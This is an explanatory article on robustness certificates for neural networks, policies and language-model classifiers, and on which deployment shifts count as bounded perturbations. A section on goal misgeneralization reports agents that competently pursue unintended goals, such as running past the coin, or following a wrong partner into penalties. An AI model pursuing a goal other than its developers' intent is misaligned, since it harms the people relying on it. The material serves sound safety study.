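# Which deployment shifts can be described as bounded perturbations, and what robustness certificates say about learned goals

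## Background: training, deployment and two ways to fail

A robustness certificate is a proof that a trained machine-learning system keeps some stated property, such as giving the same answer, on every input within a fixed distance of a checked input. The idea grew out of work on adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that the system gets them wrong. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made an image classifier mislabel photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which no viewer could notice. A certificate rules out such errors within the distance it covers.

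A *deployment shift* is any difference between the situations a system was trained in and those it meets in use. Many shifts are not caused by an attacker and have no obvious size, as when a camera lens gets dirty, a word changes meaning, or someone connects the system to a payment service. Under a shift, some systems stop performing well, while others skilfully pursue the wrong goal. It is much less clear what a robustness certificate can do about the second kind of failure.

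### Policies, rewards and distributions

A *policy* is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. For an agent that plays a video game, the observation is the picture on the screen and the action is a button press. For a language model, the observation is the text so far, including the user's request, and the action is the next piece of text or, in newer systems, a call to an outside tool. Policies usually involve chance. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines a policy as a function from the whole history of states and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. This describes a language model almost literally, since the model assigns a probability to each possible continuation and the software draws one.

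The *state* is everything about the surroundings that affects what happens next, and the observation may show only part of it. In the game, the state includes the positions of the player, the obstacles and the coin, even when they are off the screen. For a language model working on someone's computer, it includes files the model has never opened.

*Reward* is the number that the designers attach to what happens at each step. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a function R(s, a, s′) of the state before, the action, and the state after. Adding up the rewards over time, with later ones counting for less, gives the *return*:

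R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a coin worth one point adds a full point to the return if the agent picks it up at step 0, but only about 0.6 at step 50. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust a policy to raise its expected return. Developers also train language models partly in this way, often with rewards derived from human judgements of the model's answers.

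*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses "reward function" and "goal" interchangeably. A goal in this technical sense is a way of scoring what happens, and any policy can be scored by it.

Their paper also offers a convenient way to describe training and deployment. Each situation the agent might face is a *level*, such as a maze layout with a piece of cheese somewhere in it. The *training distribution* is the probability of each level appearing in training, and the *deployment distribution* is the probability of each level appearing in use. The cheese might be in the top-left corner of nearly every training maze but almost anywhere in the deployment mazes. For a language model, the levels are roughly conversations or tasks, and the two distributions differ whenever users make requests that were rare in training. This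 description assumes that the set of possible actions is the same in every level, so reweighting the old levels cannot represent the shift that occurs when a system gains a new tool after training.

### When the inputs change and when the right answer changes

Let x be an input and y the right response to it. The probability of the pair is P(x) · P(y | x), where P(x) is how often the input occurs and P(y | x) is how likely y is to be the right response to it. The thesis *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) classifies shifts by which factor changes. In a *covariate shift*, P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not. In a *concept shift*, P(y | x) changes, whether or not P(x) does.

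The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that is trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then run on cartoons. The inputs look quite different, but a cartoon cat is still a cat. Its example of concept shift is the everyday name for soft drinks, which varies across the United States. A program that learned to label a drink "soda" gives the wrong word where people say "pop", although the drink is the same.

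Concept shift can be impossible to detect from the inputs alone. In the textbook's example, the labels "cat" and "dog" swap meanings overnight while the pictures stay the same. Making the classifier handle pictures more carefully would not help.

The two categories are harder to separate than the formulas suggest. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined when deployment brings inputs that never occurred in training. In the cartoon example, if training contained no cartoons, the training data do not determine P(y | x) for a cartoon, so there is no training value to compare with the new one. People can still say that "cat" is the right answer, but they are relying on what the designers wanted, which the data did not contain. It therefore helps to read "right response" as the response the designers intend, including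 on inputs they did not think to collect.

### Measuring how far an input has moved

Saying that an input has changed only a little requires a measure of distance. Carlini and Wagner describe the three distances that researchers use most for images, with each pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

- The L0 distance counts the pixels that differ.
- The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance: square each pixel's change, add the squares, take the square root.
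- The L∞ distance ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel.

Take a grey image of four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, and alter it in three ways.

| Altered image | Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 | every pixel by 0.1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.1, 0.9 | middle pixels by 0.3 and 0.4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 | first pixel by 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

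The top image is the farthest from the original by L0 and the nearest by the other two measures. A faint haze over the whole picture is small in L∞ but as large as possible in L0, while a single dead pixel is small in L0 but large in L∞. L2 distance also depends on image size. Changing all n pixels by ε gives an L∞ distance of ε however large the image is, but an L2 distance of ε√n, so a change of 0.1 throughout a 10,000-pixel image has an L2 size of 10. A distance therefore means little without the norm and the kind of input. Carlini and Wagner add that none of the three measures perfectly matches human judgements of similarity.

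Text needs a different measure, because words do not vary continuously as brightness does. *Edit distance* is the smallest number of single-word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. (Some versions count characters or fragments of words.) Changing "The meeting is on Monday" to "The meeting is on Tuesday" takes one edit, as does changing it to "The meeting is not on Monday". Changing it to "Our meeting takes place on Monday" takes three, although the meaning stays nearly the same. Edit distance is a proper distance in the mathematical sense, but it does not measure meaning. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that it is the same in both directions, since every insertion one way is a deletion the other way. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), whose *CERT-ED* method certifies text classifiers under edit distance, suggest that the failure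 to measure meaning may be why the method lost the most accuracy on film reviews, where one "not" can turn praise into complaint.

The set of texts within even a short edit distance is large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and counting only substitutions, a five-word sentence has about 250,000 neighbours at distance one. Checking each text soon becomes infeasible as the distance grows. For images, it is infeasible even at small distances because pixels can take so many values. This is why researchers look for proofs that cover the whole set at once.

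### Threat models

A *threat model* is a statement of what may change and by how much. The term comes from computer security, where it also covers the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues ask for assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses the same three headings among others. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could swap the picture for another one.

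The limit on capabilities matters most for certificates. It usually takes the form D(x, x′) ≤ ε, which means that the altered input x′ must lie within distance ε of the original x. Here ε is the *radius*, and the inputs that satisfy the condition make up the *perturbation set*. A threat model for the game-playing agent might allow every pixel on the screen to change by up to 0.03, while one for a language model might allow any two word edits to the user's request.

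Studying the worst case is useful even without a real attacker. Carlini and colleagues give a second reason to do it, which is that random testing is bad at finding rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Searching for the worst input in the perturbation set, or proving that the set contains no bad input, depends less on chance.

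The condition D(x, x′) ≤ ε assumes that small changes under the chosen distance do not change the correct answer, as Carlini and colleagues state. This assumption nearly always holds for a perturbation of 0.03 to a photograph, but it often fails for two edits to a sentence, as the Monday meeting example shows. Carlini and colleagues also concede that limits on L0, L2 or L∞ distance match real threats imperfectly. In their view, a system that fails under such limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones, but a system that passes may still fail under realistic ones. A failed test is therefore more informative than a passed one about how a system will perform outside the laboratory.

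### Capability failure and goal misgeneralization

A system can fail in two ways after a deployment shift. In a *capability failure*, it stops acting competently and gets stuck or acts incoherently. In *goal misgeneralization*, it stays competent but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels of a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent cleared the obstacles as well as before but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

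In their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little reward after a shift, and the reason is that its behaviour, though still skilful, "appears to optimize a different reward". To make this precise they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did. On one explanation, τ came from something that optimizes a reward function R. On the other, it came from a mere device d, a policy with no aim. Each explanation gets a score, averaged over the candidates with prior weights η:

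p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agent(τ) exceeds p_device(τ) on average over its trajectories. An agent that navigates a maze to the wrong spot is easier to explain as pursuing a goal, while one that jitters in a corner is easier to explain as a device. This classification depends partly on which candidate reward functions are included and how much weight each gets.

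*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization for any learned function from inputs to outputs, including language models. It counts a system as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a short round of further training, would get it to do the task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system is capable of the intended task in the new setting, but its behaviour there fits some other goal and not the intended one. Langosco and colleagues' earlier definition lacks this capability requirement, so the two definitions can classify the same case differently. If the coin sat on a ledge that the agent could not learn to reach without long retraining, an agent that ran on to the end of the level might satisfy the earlier definition, but Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure.

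Both failures can occur in a single agent. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that was rewarded in training for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to do so by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that partner, steering round obstacles and collecting repeated penalties. Its competence made the outcome worse, since doing nothing would usually have earned about zero.

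The reward did not cause the failure in either experiment. This distinguishes goal misgeneralization from *goal misspecification*, in which developers supply a goal that poorly represents what they want. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as distinct ways a system can end up with goals that conflict with its developers' intentions.

The definitions don't specify how low "low reward" has to be. Marklund and colleagues observe that Langosco and colleagues never define it formally and that Shah and colleagues don't set a reference value either. Marklund and colleagues propose comparing a system's performance with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it, and calling the performance detrimental if it is worse.

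These claims about goals are claims about behaviour. Shah and colleagues state that their definition requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor a "desire" to pursue it, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues write of policies that behave "as if" in pursuit of a goal. Saying that the game-playing agent has the goal of reaching the end of the level summarises what it does across many levels and predicts what it will do in others. Shah and colleagues point out that several goals may fit the same behaviour in a given setting. If those goals would lead to different actions elsewhere, good behaviour in that setting cannot show which of them the system will follow.

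A robustness certificate covers a system's behaviour over a set of perturbations chosen in advance. This raises two questions. The first is which deployment shifts can be described as *bounded perturbations*, meaning changes that stay within a known radius and do not change the correct response. The second is what a certificate shows about the goal the system learned.

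## What a robustness certificate guarantees

A robustness certificate specifies a set of inputs and a perturbation set around each one, and it guarantees that a property holds throughout each perturbation set. For example, a certificate for an image classifier might guarantee that the classifier assigns the label 7 to every image within an L∞ distance of 0.03 of a particular image of a handwritten 7.

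This guarantee does not extend to the next handwritten 7, which needs a proof of its own. Researchers therefore repeat the computation over a test set and report the *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. Like ordinary accuracy, this figure is a good estimate for new images only if they resemble the test images. (Certificates for whole distributions of inputs also exist, and the next section takes them up.)

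An *invariance certificate* guarantees that the output stays the same throughout the perturbation set, whether or not the output is right. A classifier that mistakes a 7 for a 1 can have an invariance certificate for that mistake. Certified accuracy excludes such mistakes by using the labels on test images, but the images a classifier receives in deployment are unlabelled.

### Bound propagation

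A neural network computes in layers of units. In many networks, each unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. *Bound propagation* sends a range of inputs through these steps instead of a single input.

Take a unit with two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, each of which may change by up to 0.1. The unit computes

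z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.2, then h = max(0, z)

and the network answers "stop" whenever the final score, 0.8 − h, is positive.

1. The inputs range over 0.5 to 0.7 for x₁ and 0.3 to 0.5 for x₂.
2. The smallest z combines the smallest x₁ with the largest x₂, since x₂ has a negative weight: 1.0 − 1.5 + 0.2 = −0.3. The largest is 1.4 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.7.
3. The ReLU turns the range −0.3 to 0.7 into 0 to 0.7.
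4. The final score therefore lies between 0.1 and 0.8.

The score is positive throughout, so the network outputs "stop" for every allowed input. For a radius ε, the largest z is 0.2 + 5ε, and the proof works for any ε below 0.12. At ε = 0.2 the property is false, because the inputs 0.8 and 0.2 give a score of −0.4.

In larger networks, the computed ranges are usually too wide. Suppose two units both output x₁ and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but plain interval arithmetic lets the two copies vary separately and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. The extra width grows from layer to layer until the final range contains both positive and negative scores, and the proof fails. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence that a bad input exists.

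Modern tools reduce the slack in two ways. First, they carry linear functions of the inputs through the network instead of numbers, so that the two copies of x₁ cancel. Second, if the bounds are still too loose, they split the problem into cases, for example one where a particular ReLU outputs zero and one where it passes its input on. The ReLU is linear within each case, so the bounds tighten. This method is called *branch and bound*, and its weakness is the number of cases, because thirty undecided units can produce over a billion.

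### What the verification tools can handle

Developers of these tools compare them every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool must either prove the property or produce an input that violates it. Seven tools took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 there were thirteen tools and 553 networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, won both times. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second in 2026.

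A selection of the 2026 networks gives an idea of the scale.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | the turn advice obeys a stated rule |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | a safety condition holds over the whole bounded state space |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | the estimate stays in range, or moves in the right direction |
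| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | the label survives an L∞ change of 1/255 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | the label survives changes to chosen pixels |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One image-generating network in the competition has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and the VGG16 tasks start with changes to a single pixel. The type of network also matters, since transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team limited the vision transformers to two or three layers and replaced one standard component to make them tractable. These models classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

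Some perturbation sets have a physical meaning. One contains the images a camera would record if it moved slightly, by 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. Another contains handwritten digits that a second neural network has slanted. A proof about the slanted digits covers whatever the second network can produce, so its practical value depends on how well that network imitates real slanted handwriting.

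Ladner and colleagues' report also includes certified accuracies for image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained to make proofs easier. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories. The table gives results for one network design, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per proof.

| Images and L∞ radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Proofs that ran out of time |
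|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

A perturbation of radius 8/255, or about 0.03, is close to invisible, yet the CIFAR-10 classifier for that radius is 26 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than the one for 2/255. For a wider network at radius 2/255, the tool certified 60.3% of the images and timed out on 14.3%, so the network could be both correct and robust on anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6% of them.

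A certificate can also be wrong because of errors in the software that produced it. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. One set of tasks contains violations that ordinary searches tend to miss, to catch tools that "prove" false properties. Rounding can cause subtler errors, because the proofs usually concern exact arithmetic while computers work with a limited number of digits. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions allowed a small tolerance when checking violations, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. The 2026 rules removed the tolerance on inputs, but cases very close to the boundary can still depend on the machine that runs the network.

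### Randomized smoothing

Bound propagation needs access to every weight in the network, and its cost rises steeply with size. *Randomized smoothing*, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, only requires the ability to run the network many times. Given an image, the method makes thousands of copies, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, and lets the network classify them all. The label with the most votes is the answer. Let p be a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote. If p exceeds one half, the winning label stays the same for every image within an L2 distance of

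R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function: Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. With σ = 1 and p = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is about 1.64 and the radius is also about 1.64.

A one-dimensional example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the input is a single number, and the network answers "cat" whenever that number is below a threshold. If the input is a distance d below the threshold, the probability that it stays below after noise is added is p = Φ(d/σ), so d = σ Φ⁻¹(p). Moving the input up by d puts it on the threshold, where the vote splits evenly, so any smaller change leaves "cat" in the lead. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, implies that no other classifier with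 the same share of the vote can lose its majority after a change smaller than d.

The vote is a sample, so p has to come from a confidence bound, and the certificate has a small probability of being wrong. The sample size also limits the radius. If all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, one can conclude with 99% confidence only that the true share exceeds about 0.9995, which gives a radius of about 3.3σ. Raising σ raises this limit, but the added noise also obscures the image and makes the vote less decisive.

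For brightness values between 0 and 1, an L2 radius of 0.64 spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values of a VGG16 input allows each value to change by only 0.0016. That is less than half of the smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

The guarantee holds for the smoothed classifier's voting procedure, not for the network inside it. If a developer certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the network alone, perhaps because thousands of runs per image require too much compute, the deployed system has no certificate.

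### Certificates for policies

A policy acts many times, and each action affects what it meets next. Researchers usually model a faulty sensor or an attacker as follows. At step t the true state is s_t, but the policy receives s_t + δ_t, where δ_t is the perturbation, and it chooses its action from what it receives. The surroundings then respond to the action and the true state:

a_t = π(s_t + δ_t), reward R(s_t, a_t), next state drawn from P(· | s_t, a_t)

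The perturbation changes the agent's observation but not the current state, so it can affect the future only by changing the agent's actions. In the coin game, this model covers cases where the coin's pixels flicker or shift while the coin stays in place, but not levels where someone has moved the coin.

An invariance certificate for a policy guarantees that the action at a given state stays the same for every perturbation within a radius. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, compute such radii for agents that estimate the future return of each available action and take the action with the highest estimate. Their method averages the estimates over Gaussian noise and rescales them to lie between 0 and 1. If q₁ is the highest value and q₂ the runner-up, the action is safe from any change up to an L2 size of

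r = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

With σ = 0.1, values of 0.9 and 0.1 give a radius of 0.13, while values of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.013. The radius therefore varies from moment to moment, depending on how clear the choice is. Wu and colleagues tested nine training methods on several games. In the table-tennis game Pong, the radius rose and fell periodically during play for all nine. Agents in Freeway, a road-crossing game, were far easier to certify and could tolerate noise with a σ of up to 1, while in Pong a σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost every method.

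If every perturbation is smaller than the smallest certified radius along the agent's path, no action changes, so in a deterministic environment the return doesn't change either. But a single step where the agent barely prefers one action over another makes that smallest radius tiny. The guarantee then covers only tiny perturbations, even if that step hardly affects the return. In Pong, for example, the paddle's position makes little difference while the ball is flying away from it, as Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) note in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*.

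A *return certificate* avoids this problem. It guarantees that the total reward stays above a stated level, even if some actions change. One method in CROP finds this level by search. For a given perturbation size, the radii determine which actions the policy might take at each state. The method tries all of them, repeats this at each resulting state, and reports the lowest return among all the paths. This return is a guaranteed lower bound when the environment is deterministic, but the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, three possible actions at each of ten steps give 59,049 paths.

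Smoothing offers a cheaper way, at the price of some probability of error. In Kumar and colleagues' method, the agent adds Gaussian noise to every observation before acting. The attacker has one budget B for the whole episode, so that the squared L2 sizes of all the perturbations add up to at most B², and may decide how to spend it while watching the game. This freedom creates a difficulty that image classifiers do not have. Later perturbations can depend on earlier noise, and the formula for a single image then no longer applies. Kumar and colleagues prove that the bound for an attacker who spends the entire budget on the first observation is also valid for every other way of spending it. If the return reaches some level with probability p when nobody interferes, then under attack it still does so with probability at least

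Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

For p = 0.95, the guaranteed probability falls to 0.74 with a budget of σ and to 0.36 with a budget of 2σ. On Pong and on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the smoothed agents had a higher guaranteed average return than undefended agents achieved under a practical attack.

The same small sensor error is much harder to certify against over a long task than over a short one, because a limit of ε on each of H observations allows a total perturbation of up to ε√H. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1, and ε = 0.01. Over 100 steps the total is 0.1, or one standard deviation, and a bound of this form in CROP guarantees that the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the returns without an attack. Over 10,000 steps the total is ten standard deviations, and the bound guarantees practically nothing.

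*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) tightens these bounds. Kumar and colleagues had set thresholds on the return and bounded the probability of passing each one. ReCePS instead bounds how far an attack can shift the probability distribution over whole episodes, then computes the lowest average return of any distribution within that bound. Mu and colleagues used 1,000 simulated episodes to set up the calculation and another 10,000 to evaluate it, at 99% confidence. Their bounds were higher than those of policy smoothing at larger budgets, most clearly on Freeway, although the advantage shrank as the noise increased. They also extended the approach to L1 budgets and to attacks that change the agent's actions, where the budget is the number of actions changed.

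An average can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, therefore certify a quantity that penalises variation:

(1/β) log E[exp(β × return)], with β below zero

For an agent whose return is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average is 0.5, but this measure with β = −0.6 gives 0.43. The experiments used Cartpole, a simulated lunar landing and a machine-maintenance problem, with noise levels of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.5. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified values, up to a point. In the lunar landing, the bounds improved as the training parameter went from −0.3 to −0.7 and dropped at −0.8. A possible explanation comes from the maintenance problem, where a risk-averse policy repairs the machine earlier, so a small error in the reading is less likely to change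 its decision. But a policy that repairs far too early wastes money whatever the reading.

These certificates weaken as the budget grows relative to the noise. For an L1 budget ε, Li and colleagues show that perturbing the first observation moves the distribution of episodes by a total variation distance of at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, where 0 means no change and 1 means no overlap. At the lunar-landing noise level, this bound is 0.68 for a budget of 0.1 and 0.95 for a budget of 0.2. If returns range from 0 to 1 and average 0.9 without the perturbation, the bound alone guarantees an average of 0.22 for the smaller budget and nothing for the larger. Li and colleagues tested budgets of up to 1, at which the bound is 1 to within rounding.

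Li and colleagues also assume that the perturbation affects only the initial state, reasoning that an early disturbance influences everything afterwards. Kumar and colleagues had proved a reduction of this kind for L2 budgets. Where Li and colleagues rely on the assumption without such a proof, they have shown the bound only for a disturbance at the first step.

*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) starts instead with the loss of value the user is willing to accept, and looks for the largest deviation in the observation model that keeps the loss within that limit. This form of the result may be more useful for choosing a sensor, because it gives a tolerance to compare with the sensor's specifications.

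### Certificates for language models

Most existing certificates for language models concern tasks with few possible answers, such as deciding whether a review is positive. For example, the CERT-ED method of Huang and colleagues adapts randomized smoothing to text by deleting words at random instead of adding Gaussian noise, then classifying many shortened copies.

Bound propagation applies to language models only indirectly. In safeNLP, a set of tasks in VNN-COMP, a small classifier must detect whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine, or whether a medical query calls for caution. The designers take a sentence and produce many variants with the same meaning, by changing characters or words or by having a language model rephrase it. Another language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each variant into a list of numbers. The designers then draw the smallest box containing all these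 lists, and the verification tool must prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

The proof covers only the classifier, which has 30 inputs, 128 hidden units and about 4,000 parameters, and not Sentence-BERT. If a user phrases the question in a way that the designers did not generate, Sentence-BERT may place it outside the box, where the certificate does not apply. The box may also contain embeddings of sentences with a different meaning, for which the certified answer would be wrong. The proof is exact for the classifier's numerical inputs, but how well it applies to what people write depends on which variants the designers chose.

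Smoothing treats the model as a black box, so it can in principle work with a model of any size, though thousands of runs for each prompt require a lot of computation. The greater obstacle is that smoothing certifies the majority answer, and open-ended replies may not have one. A hundred runs of a sentiment classifier produce many identical answers, but a hundred runs of a chatbot asked to write a letter may produce a hundred different letters. A developer can avoid this problem by sorting the replies into a few kinds, such as "refuses" and "complies", and certifying the kind. The guarantee then covers only the label that the sorting procedure assigns. Two replies labelled "complies" could contain very different instructions or, if the model operates tools, very different sequences of actions.

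## When a shift counts as a bounded perturbation

Deployment may supply inputs outside a certificate's perturbation set. Even an input inside it may call for a different answer than before, or the usual action may have a different result. A deployment shift is a bounded perturbation only if it meets five conditions:

1. The system has the same possible inputs and outputs as before.
2. Each deployment input can be paired with an input like those in training that lies within a stated distance, the radius.
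3. The right response is the same for both members of the pair.
4. The world behind the observation is unchanged, or changes only within a stated set.
5. The radius is known before deployment.

This five-part test combines assumptions that existing certificates rely on separately, often as part of their definitions. It does not come from any one paper.

### Breaking one condition at a time

A hypothetical machine photographs parcels on a conveyor belt and sends each one down chute A or chute B. Its developers have a certificate that the choice of chute stays the same if each pixel changes by at most 0.03. Each change below violates one of the five conditions and meets the other four.

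The owners install chute C for returned goods and add it to the machine's options, although no returned goods have arrived yet. The photographs and the correct chute for each parcel are the same as before. But the guarantee fails because the set of outputs has changed. The proof compared only the scores for A and B and contains no bound on the score for C, so the machine might now send an ordinary parcel down C.

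Suppose a technician remounts the camera upside down. The parcels and their correct chutes stay the same, and we can calculate in advance how much each picture will change. The change exceeds the bound because black print lands where there was pale cardboard, so some pixels change by nearly 1. This failure depends on how we measure distance. If we measure it by rotation, the change is 180 degrees, and a different proof could cover every rotation up to that angle.

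A manager decides that parcels for the north should go down B instead of A. No pixel changes, so every deployment picture is at distance zero from a training picture. The certificate still holds, but it now guarantees that the machine will keep sending these parcels down A, which has become the wrong answer.

The arm that pushes the parcels wears out and drops one in five. The machine still receives the same pictures and makes the same correct choices, so an invariance certificate for the choice of chute is unaffected. A return certificate for the number of parcels delivered per hour may fail, because its proof depends on a working arm. A proof can allow for some wear by covering a stated range of arms, such as those that drop at most one parcel in ten. This condition makes no difference for a system that only labels pictures and whose labels don't affect later pictures.

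Finally, suppose dust settles on the lens. It never changes a pixel by more than 0.02, so the certificate covers every picture, but nobody measured the dust beforehand. If it had changed pixels by 0.05, the developers would have had the same certificate and been just as confident in it. The theorem holds whether or not anyone knows the size of the change, but the test includes this last condition because a guarantee is useful before deployment only if someone has reason to think it applies.

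Researchers rarely derive the radius from a deployment. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences and found that 12 reported results for a single radius. Certain radii have become standard for each image dataset, and Risse and colleagues knew of no stated reason for them.

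The choice of radius can decide which system looks best. Risse and colleagues compared four robust training methods on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. At an L∞ radius of 1/255, adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked pictures, had the lowest error at 38%, compared with 43% for a method that trains on a worst-case loss. At 8/255, adversarial training had the highest error of the four at 92%, and the worst-case loss method had the lowest at 73%. These figures come from attacks, so the true worst-case errors may be higher. Choosing between the two classifiers therefore requires knowing how far deployment inputs will move.

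### How large a radius can be

Any two pictures of the same size are a bounded distance apart. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, no pixel can change by more than 1, so a photograph of a parcel is within L∞ distance 1 of a photograph of the sea. Calling a shift "bounded" is therefore informative only if the bound is smaller than the distance at which the right response changes.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by at most 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. A classifier therefore cannot have certificates of radius 0.5 for both a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog, because it would have to label the grey picture as both.

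The upper limit on the radius is usually lower for a particular collection of pictures. Suppose two pictures with different right labels are a distance 2r apart. The picture halfway between them is at distance r from both, and a classifier can give it only one label, so no classifier can be right everywhere within distance r of each picture. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) treats sufficient separation between pictures with different labels as a necessary condition for robustness.

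Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the separation between classes in four standard image datasets. The table gives the L∞ distance between the two closest training images with different labels, half that distance, and the perturbation radius they list as typical in experiments.

| Collection | Closest pair | Half | Typical radius |
|---|---|---|---|
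| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

The typical radii are all below the ceiling, though the SVHN radius is close to it and some researchers use 0.3 for MNIST. The SVHN figure also excludes three of about 73,000 pictures. One was very noisy, and the other two were identical but had different labels. Including the identical pair would make the separation zero.

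Yang and colleagues also prove a converse. If every two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member is correct on every input less than r from any picture. For example, an input less than r from a cat picture must be more than r from every dog picture, because otherwise the two pictures would be less than 2r apart. Accuracy and robustness are therefore compatible in principle at the usual radii, and Yang and colleagues attribute robust classifiers' loss of accuracy to current training methods.

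These ceilings measure gaps between pictures that happen to be in a collection, so they are not safe distances. Someone can change a picture's correct label with an alteration much smaller than the gap to any other picture in the collection.

### Bounding the shift of a whole distribution

A single radius for all inputs is a strict requirement, because cloud might darken some of the parcel photographs a great deal and leave others unchanged. A bound on the *Wasserstein distance* relaxes this requirement by limiting the average change instead.

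The Wasserstein distance compares training and deployment data by pairing their examples. Suppose three training photographs have average brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and three deployment photographs have 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Pairing them in order gives differences of 0.1, 0 and 0.1, which average 0.067. Pairing 0.2 with 0.9 and 0.8 with 0.3 instead raises the average to 0.4. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average difference that any pairing gives, here 0.067.

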